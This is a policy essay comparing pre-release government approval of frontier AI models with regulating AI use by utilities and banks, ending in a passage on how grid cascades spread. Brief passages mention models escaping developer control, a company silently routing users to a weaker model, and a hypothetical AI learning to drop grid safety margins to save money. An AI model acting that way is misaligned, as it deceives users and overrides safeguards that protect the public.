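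The rule for what happens when an agency misses its deadline can matter as much as the agency's power to refuse. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to object to an unsafe drug, after which the manufacturer could normally start selling it. Congress extended the time and strengthened the agency's powers in 1962. OpenAI's framework for AI resembles the 1938 rule, since developers could release a model if CAISI had not finished its review. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so cutting CAISI's budget would weaken the law without a vote to change it.

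| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Can the government block release? | If the agency is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | A system run by a new Commerce Department regulator | Yes, approval is required | The model presumably waits |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | A new Department of AI reviews models | Yes, approval is required | The model waits, and the initial pause lasts until the department is ready |
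| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Great American AI Act draft | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Private organizations with government licenses (July text) | Yes, in the revised version | Release probably doesn't depend on prior approval |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Still in dispute | Yes, but companies can go to court | Not settled |
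| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No deadline for tests; a developer that cooperates can probably release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Models sorted by hazard level | Independent examiners inside the companies | Relies on required safeguards and penalties | Examiners work during development |

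### Which infrastructure failures the laws count

The scope of a government's power to block a model for "catastrophic risk" depends on how that phrase is defined, and some definitions would exclude most of the power grid and bank failures discussed here.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill's list of "critical harms" included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The list also covered other grave harms to public safety of similar severity, which might have included an unintended blackout.

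SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't mention infrastructure.

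The July text of the FRONTIER Act copies most of this definition and adds help with cyber weapons. The addition covers a case that SB 53's definition might miss, an attack on a grid in which a criminal closely directs the model throughout.

If a utility's AI forecast far too little demand before a storm, and the shortage killed 246 people, as the Texas blackout of 2021 did, the deaths would be well over the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The event still wouldn't count under either, because the model would not have attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control. A bank run set off by AI agents would probably not count either, because the withdrawals would be legal and the FRONTIER Act does not treat a fall in share value as a loss of property.

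S. 2938 has a much wider definition. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include threats to critical infrastructure, as federal law defines it, so a forecasting error could qualify even if no one intended harm. But the definition determines what the Energy Department should study, not which models it may block.

Such wording can also stay unsettled for years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

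### Europe's rules for electricity and banking

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting. For infrastructure, the European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their setting, regardless of model size. It treats AI systems as high-risk if companies intend them as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

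Under the Act's explanation, a safety component protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the safety of people and property, but is not needed for the infrastructure to work. Software that watches for dangerous pressure in a pipe clearly qualifies. A program that forecasts demand to help an operator schedule power plants is a doubtful case, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout. Components that serve only cybersecurity are excluded.

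Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In the electricity sector, the provider, which has the most to gain from passing, does this itself. It examines its own documents and procedures, signs a declaration and registers the system with national authorities. No outside body has to test the system or approve its release, but regulators can investigate later.

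The EU AI Act covers banking much less than power grids. It classes systems used to judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, mainly because they can discriminate, but expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud filter would therefore fall outside the high-risk class even if it froze a million accounts by mistake. The high-risk list also omits payment systems, and separate EU financial law covers banks' operational failures.

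These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a good deal of grid software could remain exempt for years.

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report incidents, but they do not have to wait for approval.

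### China's registration before public release

China is closer to pre-deployment approval. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. This is legally a filing, but in practice the company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national office also reviews the application, and the service doesn't open to the public until the regulator accepts the application.

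The company does most of the testing, as in *Certified Safe*. Under the technical standard for these assessments, it must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, so a government can evidently review large numbers of models before release.

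But the reviewers mostly look for forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The standard lists critical infrastructure and automatic control among the uses that need more accurate and reliable answers, but written test questions reveal little about how a model would behave while connected to a substation. The measures also don't apply to AI that an organization develops or uses without offering it to the public, so a Chinese grid company or bank can run a model in its own operations without registering it.

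## The case for regulating use by grid operators and banks instead

Critics of pre-deployment approval doubt that any agency can tell how a model would behave in a substation or a bank by examining the model alone. They would rather have the authorities that already inspect utilities and banks regulate how those companies use AI.

### Why the installation matters more than the model

A model can mismanage a power grid only after a utility connects it to the grid and decides what it may control. Those decisions can affect the danger more than the model's quality does, and the utility already has a regulator.

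Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year for switching equipment on a grid, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If the assistant acts alone, it makes 10 dangerous errors a year. If an engineer reviews each recommendation and misses 5 percent of the dangerous ones, the number falls to 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5, or one every two years. To get the same result without the engineer, the developer would have to cut the model's rate of dangerous errors by a factor of 20. The utility could reduce the harm further by letting the assistant switch only one line at a time, since operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line. The engineer would probably miss more than 5 percent, however, because people tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right.

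Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, make the argument more generally in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email can look like ordinary business mail, so a model without access to the attachment can't detect the misuse, and could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to sit outside the model, where an attacker would use its output. A command to open a circuit breaker is similarly ambiguous, because it could be for routine maintenance or sabotage.

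They think the argument also applies to many accidents, "though less strongly". Safety engineers would probably put it more strongly. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the place where people will use it. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models usually covers dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model evading human control.

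Some faults also appear only after installation. *When AI Meets the Power Grid* (Antukh, 2026) describes a model that predicts when a power plant's equipment needs maintenance. The model passes every standard review, but six months later the sensor data no longer resemble its training data. It misses alerts, and a turbine runs past the point when it needed service. Antukh, who heads information security at the Philippine company AboitizPower, recommends introducing such systems in stages. An agency that examined the model before release could not have tested it on sensor data that didn't exist yet.

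The argument is weaker for hacking. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that many safeguards belong with the user but argues that others belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that openly released models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. That judgment has held up poorly, at least for frontier models, now that Claude Mythos Preview has found flaws in every major operating system.

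Even so, some people prefer to start from existing law. Lorica (2026) writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that he would normally rely on each industry's existing laws to regulate the AI used there, though he also supports independent testing of AI companies and finds short delays for safety tests reasonable. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

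Existing regulators also know whom they regulate. Mittelsteadt warns against attaching AI rules to the label "critical infrastructure," which Mittelsteadt found covers casinos in the US. Officials designed the label after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for sharing information, and Mittelsteadt calculates that 3 of its 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy. Grid regulators use much narrower definitions, based on voltage and generating capacity.

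### What a utility must do before it changes a control room

The United States made its grid reliability standards mandatory after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million Americans and Canadians. Under a 2005 law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. Fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The standards cover the high-voltage grid, including in Texas, while states regulate most local lines that reach homes.

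If a utility wants to install an AI assistant in a control room, it must first decide whether the security standards apply. They do if the assistant's failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A tool that only gives advice may not be covered. If the standards apply, the utility rates the system's potential impact as high, medium or low. If the rating is high or medium, it must assess the supplier's security risks, authorize everyone who has access, and keep a record of the installed software.

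Before changing that software, the utility must work out which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards it must confirm that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must normally also test the change beforehand, either on a copy of the system or in a way that limits the danger to the real one.

These tests cover things like passwords and network barriers, but not the quality of the assistant's advice. Other standards deal with bad advice indirectly, by requiring certified operators, an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, and a plan for losing the main control center. A utility that broke an operating standard because of an AI tool would still be responsible, which gives it a reason to check the tool's output.

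If that isn't enough, regulators could also require approval before a grid operator or bank uses AI. The owner of an American nuclear plant already needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission for some changes to the plant's control systems. A utility could need permission before it lets AI open circuit breakers. Examiners would then see the real installation, though they would have to repeat the work at each utility.

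None of the NERC standards described here mentions AI, but auditors have begun to apply them to it. On October 13, FERC staff published the lessons from their 2026 security audits. According to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks that the standards protect. Utilities generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information.

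Updates are harder to control. A supplier can update a model, and so change the recommendations an operator sees, without changing the utility's record of installed software. As Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out, the utility's review process may then never start. A utility could require the supplier by contract to announce each update and let the utility test it. An approving agency might also examine the new version, but it wouldn't see the effect on the utility's control room.

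NERC has also been writing rules for AI companies as customers. The proposed standards would cover computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more from high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules address the danger that large data centers pose to the grid by drawing power or suddenly disconnecting, not the use of AI in control rooms. NERC has published a white paper on that use, summarized by the American Public Power Association, but it isn't binding.

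### CISA's advice and New York's inquiry

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from the AI testing center CAISI) published the most specific official advice on AI in industrial control systems. CISA wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks specific to AI, decide whether they need it for the task, settle who is responsible for it, and make sure people can oversee and override it.

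They doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, should make safety decisions in such systems at all. Where possible, they want data to flow out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a way back in. They also tell operators to test AI before connecting it to live equipment, and to ask suppliers which products contain AI. An operator that followed all this advice would be much less exposed to a bad model. But the advice is voluntary, and the careless operators who most need it are less likely to follow it.

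New York's Public Service Commission has legal power over the state's utilities, but so far it has used that power mainly to gather information about their use of AI. Its order of September 17, 2026, widely described as an audit, gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commissioners' worries, which include invented answers, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

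The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes small demand-forecasting programs, which any proposal based on training computation would miss. The lists should include software for predicting outages and the New York Power Authority's AI for analyzing drone images of vegetation. The commission hasn't yet prohibited any uses of AI, but it will know which systems its utilities use, which no approving agency could learn by examining models.

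### What bank supervisors expect

American banks have followed official guidance on "model risk", the danger of acting on a wrong or misused calculation, since 2011. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. Under the new version, a bank should check that a model's method makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. The bank should do this even for models it buys from a supplier. For example, it would count how many of the payments blocked by a fraud filter were fraudulent.

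But the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that these tools are too "novel and rapidly evolving" to include. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud filter but not an agent that moves customers' money. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026) leaves the excluded tools to each bank's own risk management.

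The guidance also isn't enforceable. Failing to follow it won't by itself bring criticism from supervisors, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Supervisors can still criticize a bank if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, as the consultancy KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains. In June, regulators were asking banks how they used AI but weren't yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

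On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework covers payments, fraud detection and other uses, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. A bank may rate an AI system's risk by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts.

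An approval rule based on a model's capability would rank those two systems in the opposite order. The OCC's ranking makes more sense for operating failures, because a draft can't take money out of an account.

The OCC's framework distinguishes between a person who must approve an action before the AI takes it and one who watches and can step in. The second arrangement offers little protection if the AI acts too quickly. An employee might stop a payment agent within a minute, but by then it could have sent thousands of payments. The framework also covers testing, updates and recovery from failures, and it gives examiners better questions to ask. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it creates no enforceable requirements.

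### Binding rules for banks and their suppliers in Europe

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has bound banks and other financial companies since January 17, 2025. The act covers information technology failures in general, so it can apply to an AI service without mentioning AI specifically.

Under DORA, a bank must test its systems, keep a register of its technology contracts, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. It must also consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. The bank must report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. Many large institutions must also let testers simulate a realistic attack on their live systems at least every three years.

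European authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and then inspect it. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The authorities can recommend changes and fine a supplier that won't cooperate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend use of its service. So a regulator can get a dangerous AI service out of banks without deciding whether the developer may sell it elsewhere.

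American bank regulators have a weaker version of this power. A 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and since 2022 banks have had to notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours. FERC and NERC have no comparable authority over a utility's software suppliers and can only require the utility to choose and manage them carefully.

### Shared suppliers, outside agents and attackers

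Regulating use works best when an AI makes a mistake inside one company, and less well when the danger comes from many companies together. Each bank can judge its own dependence on a model, but it may not know how many other banks rely on the same one.

FERC's auditors found a similar problem that didn't involve AI. Affiliates and outside companies were monitoring and controlling power plants for several operators from a single point. Together, the plants were large enough for a medium-impact rating, but each operator counted only its own plants and chose the low rating. A faulty AI system at that single point could have affected all of the plants. Inventories like New York's could reveal such overlaps if regulators in different states combined them, but they could still miss that one developer supplies the model behind dozens of differently named products.

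After a failure, regulators would also have to distinguish faults in the model from mistakes in how it was used. Lorica raises this as a problem for lawsuits, but it affects supervision too. A utility may be unable to fix a fault in the model, and a regulator with no power over the developer can't order a repair.

Bank supervisors have no authority over the AI agents that companies use to manage their own cash. The OCC does suggest that banks plan for outside agents that contact them through their websites and other channels. A bank could, for example, limit how many requests an agent may send per minute. But depositors are entitled to their money, and a limit during a scare might frighten more of them. Similarly, on the grid, some companies use AI to control thousands of home batteries or car chargers, each far too small to be covered by NERC's standards.

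Advocates of regulating use can answer that stronger defenses help against attacks whether the attacker uses an approved model, a stolen one or a foreign one that no American agency examined. This is an advantage over approval. But if a new model can find flaws faster than utilities can repair them, rules for utilities won't slow attackers down, while delaying the model's release might. Security standards are also lighter for low-impact systems, and regulators can apply them only to companies they know about. The auditors found one power producer that had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering.

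### Incident reporting and manual fallback

Advocates of regulating use expect some failures despite the rules. One of their proposals is mandatory incident reporting, so that companies can learn from each other's failures. Utilities already have to report serious outages and cyberattacks. A single incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). But if an AI tool recommends a dangerous switching operation and the operator catches it, the utility may not have to report it, because there was no outage or attack.

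Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because a similar incident could end in a crash. Ortega wants near misses involving AI to be reported too, but he would require developers to report them, and developers may never hear of a mistake in a control room. He acknowledges that users and companies that build on a model may also need a way to report. Reports from utilities and banks would be most useful if they went to both the developer and an authority that could order it to fix the model. That authority would have to regulate the developer too, although it wouldn't need to approve each release.

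The other answer is manual fallback, the ability to turn off the AI and continue without it. Antukh calls for rigorous tests of this. Nobody has to predict why the AI will fail, because fallback works equally well after a bad forecast, a faulty update or a break-in, provided that the older equipment still works and staff still know how to use it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to leave utilities with fewer such staff, so a regulator would have to require regular drills and enough people to carry them out.

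A bank can't process millions of payments by hand, so if its fraud filter broke, it would have to fall back on older software or a simple limit on the size of transfers. Either would let through more fraud or block more honest customers. That may be tolerable for a day, but to find out whether the fallback could last a week, the bank would have to switch the filter off and try, which few banks would do unless a supervisor made them.

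## The case against a government veto

Good rules for utilities and banks would not settle whether the government should also be able to block a model's release. Some critics oppose that power no matter how well the grid is regulated, though most of them accept some testing before release and few want to leave AI companies alone.

The Trump administration took this position in an executive order of June 2, 2026, which invites developers to let the government test models with advanced hacking abilities. The order rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Burg and Worcester, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology and formerly its "AI czar", cited that clause to people who feared an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He understood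 the order to cover only large jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not every new version of an existing model. The White House science office said that oversight of every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Dean Ball, who had worked in that office, thought the order created a licensing system in practice, and he criticized the veto this gave the government. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The administration had made Anthropic withdraw Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

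The critics give several reasons for their opposition. A well-written law could meet some of them but not others.

### No agreed meaning of "safe"

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that no agency could certify an AI model as safe. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, shares Carpenter and Ezell's doubt that regulators could list a model's possible harms. He contrasts this uncertainty with the measurable risks of a drug and attributes it to a model's billions of parameters and almost unlimited range of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models still can't stop them from inventing facts, and he doubts that officials would do better. He argues that a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".

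On a power grid, that false security could itself be dangerous. Because the government had approved the model, a utility might stop having an engineer review its recommendations.

Lyons opposes approval in principle. His reasoning is persuasive against certifying a model for every possible use, but less so against a narrow test, such as whether a model can break into a copy of a substation's control software. Lyons himself says Anthropic's in-house testing revealed what Mythos could do. Government testers with the same access could presumably have found it too.

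Other critics think the science is immature but still want a regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include former technical officials, finds "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models outgrow the tests, testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the system. These critics see such gaps as problems to solve in designing the regulator.

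Ball's complaint was more practical. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Publishing the criteria would address his complaint but not Lyons's.

### A veto in the president's hands

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) writes that after the ruling every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. He concludes that a president could fire any official who made an unwelcome decision about a model. A president could use that power to block a safe model from a company the president disliked, or to get a dangerous one from a friend approved. Gadinis therefore opposes both the new department that Sanders wants and the office with blocking powers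 that Thune wants.

This objection applies to any American agency with a veto, and Congress couldn't easily answer it by declaring the agency independent. It would also apply to FERC, the federal grid regulator, so regulating utilities instead doesn't avoid the problem. But a veto over one company's product is probably easier to abuse than a standard that binds every utility.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the same worry about the restrictions on Fable and Mythos, which followed a public dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. The foreign policy think tank warns that officials could use safety powers to discipline companies that don't cooperate. It is also worried about the companies' own power. At release, if Anthropic suspected that a user wanted Fable's answers to train a competing model, it sent the request to a weaker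 model without telling the user. Two days later, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. Stimson wants both governments and companies to have less control over AI, and abolishing the government's veto would do nothing to limit the companies.

*America should not imprison frontier AI*, a July 2026 editorial in The Economist, accepts that the government should have a role. It says elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then "stand back" while experts evaluate the models. It welcomes an evaluation period before release but objects to a badly designed process in which officials made up the rules as they went along and bargained with individual companies.

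### An advantage for large companies

Lyons expects the cost of compliance to keep new companies out. If a review cost $10 million regardless of the developer's size, it would take 0.1 percent of a year's revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 percent from one with $100 million. Lyons says economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, and he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly says that the largest AI companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

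Some of their competitors agree. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez still wants guardrails, but he disputes who writes them and who gets to take part.

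An exemption for less capable models would remove much of the burden. Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that would cover most startups and university researchers. It wouldn't help a startup trying to build a frontier model. For those startups, the objection holds against any approval system, because a fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company.

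Lyons adds that licensing pushes developers to make their products more alike. If he is right, requiring approval could worsen the problem of shared defects, since utilities and banks would choose among fewer and more similar models.

### Useful releases would have to wait

The June order gives the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). In a passage quoted on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer, Ball explained that a company recovers most of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period.

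The Economist worries more about people without access to the models. If regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few organizations with access would gain great power, and the public would face a sudden leap in capability when the models came out. Gradual releases would give people time to adapt.

This objection allows for a short review, and a firm deadline would prevent long delays. But if developers may release a model once the deadline passes, they no longer need approval. Anyone who insists on a guaranteed release date therefore opposes required approval itself, even if they accept the tests.

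### Foreign and open-weight models

The Economist points out that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones and that most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. The United States could ban them at home, but their developers would still have China's huge market. Stimson cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the most capable ones by six to nine months, and it expected an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

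This is a strong argument against holding a model back permanently, but a weak one against a delay of a few months if utilities and banks use the time to repair their software. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos".

Foreign models matter mainly for attacks, because an attacker can use whatever model is available. A regulator, however, could forbid a utility to install an unapproved model in its control room, wherever the developer is based.

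### What the critics would do instead

Sacks instead prefers the voluntary testing in the June order. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask whether its model is capable enough to be covered by the framework and may give the government early access. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who receive the model before the public does.

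Such staged access could protect the grid and the banks from attacks by giving defenders a head start. *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that Anthropic had already tried it with Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose members included JPMorgan Chase. Lyons stresses that Anthropic did this without a government mandate. Staged access offers less protection against operating failures, since a bank looking for security flaws in its own software learns little about how the model would handle customers' payments.

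A head start is useful only if companies can repair the flaws they find. The June order created a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to distribute repairs. Stimson wants more money for this work, and suggests detecting intruders by their unusual behavior, which doesn't require knowing which flaw they used. It criticizes the administration for restricting models while proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

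Lyons also counts on lawsuits to show which capabilities and uses cause real injury, and industry standards could develop from the results. That might work for common, small harms, but it is poorly suited to a regional blackout, because the evidence would come after the disaster and the damages could exceed the developer's assets.

Several critics would give the testing to an industry body under public oversight. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Hassabis proposed an equivalent for AI in July 2026, with independent experts on its board and mostly industry funding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal. The SEC would be a natural supervisor because it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate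 powers to such bodies, as Fortune (2026) explains. Whether an AI version would be constitutional is uncertain, and Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on that question.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The industry body would then have its own veto, so the plan addresses the objection about politicians better than the one about large companies.

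Gadinis proposes a different arrangement, based on accounting. Accountants founded an international standards committee in 1973, and in 2001 a reform separated the board that writes the standards from the firms that paid for it. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto the choice of board members, but nothing else. For AI, a similar board would write the safety requirements, outside auditors would check that each company followed them, and no official would rule on a particular model.

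The Economist mentions electric power as another industry with a suitable structure. But NERC's standards bind the companies that run the grid, not their software suppliers. A faithful copy of NERC would therefore produce more regulation at the point of use and no tests of frontier models.

The obvious weakness of these bodies is that industry funds them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the system in which issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, a system that lost the public's trust in 2008. Steele (2026) also draws on financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, and concludes that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation "but never the entire thing".

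So far, Washington has chosen a looser approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

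### Who makes the final decision

Advocates of approval reply that voluntary tests, staged access and lawsuits still let the developer decide whether to release. When Trump signed the June order, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Burg and Worcester report that his group asked Congress to make the review mandatory.

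The reply is strongest against Lyons's use of Mythos as proof that companies can police themselves, because one company's care doesn't stop others from releasing dangerous models. Suppose five developers build models that can break into grid control systems, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding its model back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, and attackers need only one release. Reputation and the threat of lawsuits might make each company more likely to hold back, but the overall risk would still depend most on the least careful company.

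For a utility's own AI, the developer's decision isn't final in any case, since the utility must still choose to install the model.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, but both complied, according to Claims Journal. According to The Economist, the United States is unlikely to stop licensing releases now that it has started. If so, defeating a bill that creates a formal veto would leave officials with the informal one, which has no published criteria.

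## Could an AI system cause a cascading blackout?

The dispute over a government veto matters to electricity customers only if AI could plausibly black out a region. Grids routinely lose lines and generators, but customers rarely notice because operators keep enough spare capacity to absorb the loss. To cause a regional blackout, an AI error would therefore have to use up that spare capacity before such a loss or affect several parts of the grid at once.

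### How the loss of one line can spread

Suppose three identical lines connect a group of power plants to a city. Each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW) and is carrying 80 MW. Lightning knocks out one line, and its power shifts almost instantly to the other two, which now carry 120 MW each. That is over their limit, so they disconnect as well, and the city loses power.

If the lines had carried 200 MW or less in total, the two remaining lines would have carried at most 100 MW each, and nobody would have lost power. For n identical lines with a limit of C each, the safe total is (n − 1) × C. This is an example of what engineers call the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N parts to keep working after it loses any one of them. On a real grid, power divides unevenly among many paths, so operators use software to simulate the loss of each major line and generator. After a real loss, they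 have to adjust the grid, generally within about half an hour, so that it could survive another.

An AI system could learn to break the rule because obeying it costs money. Suppose power that arrives over the lines is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than power from a plant in the city. When the city needs 240 MW, the rule allows only 200 MW over the lines, and the local plant must supply the rest. Ignoring the rule would save 40 × $20 = $800 an hour, or $80,000 a year if demand is that high for 100 hours. If each of the three lines fails once a year at a random time, a failure will occur during those hours 3 × 100 / 8,760 = 0.034 times a year, or about once in 29 years. A few years of records would probably contain no such failure, so a system that learned from them could treat the spare capacity as waste.

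Ordinary scheduling software treats the N-1 rule as a fixed limit, but that limit depends on estimates of how much each line can carry. A line can carry more on a cold, windy day because the air cools it, and an operator might use AI to estimate how much more. If the AI estimates 120 MW per line when the true figure is 110, the software will allow a total of 240 MW. One lightning strike could then black out the city even though the software followed the N-1 rule exactly.

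### What normally stops a cascade

Relays disconnect a line or generator when local measurements indicate danger. They can open a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit. But each relay protects one piece of equipment, regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line to prevent fires and melted wires, the power shifts to other lines and can overload them too.

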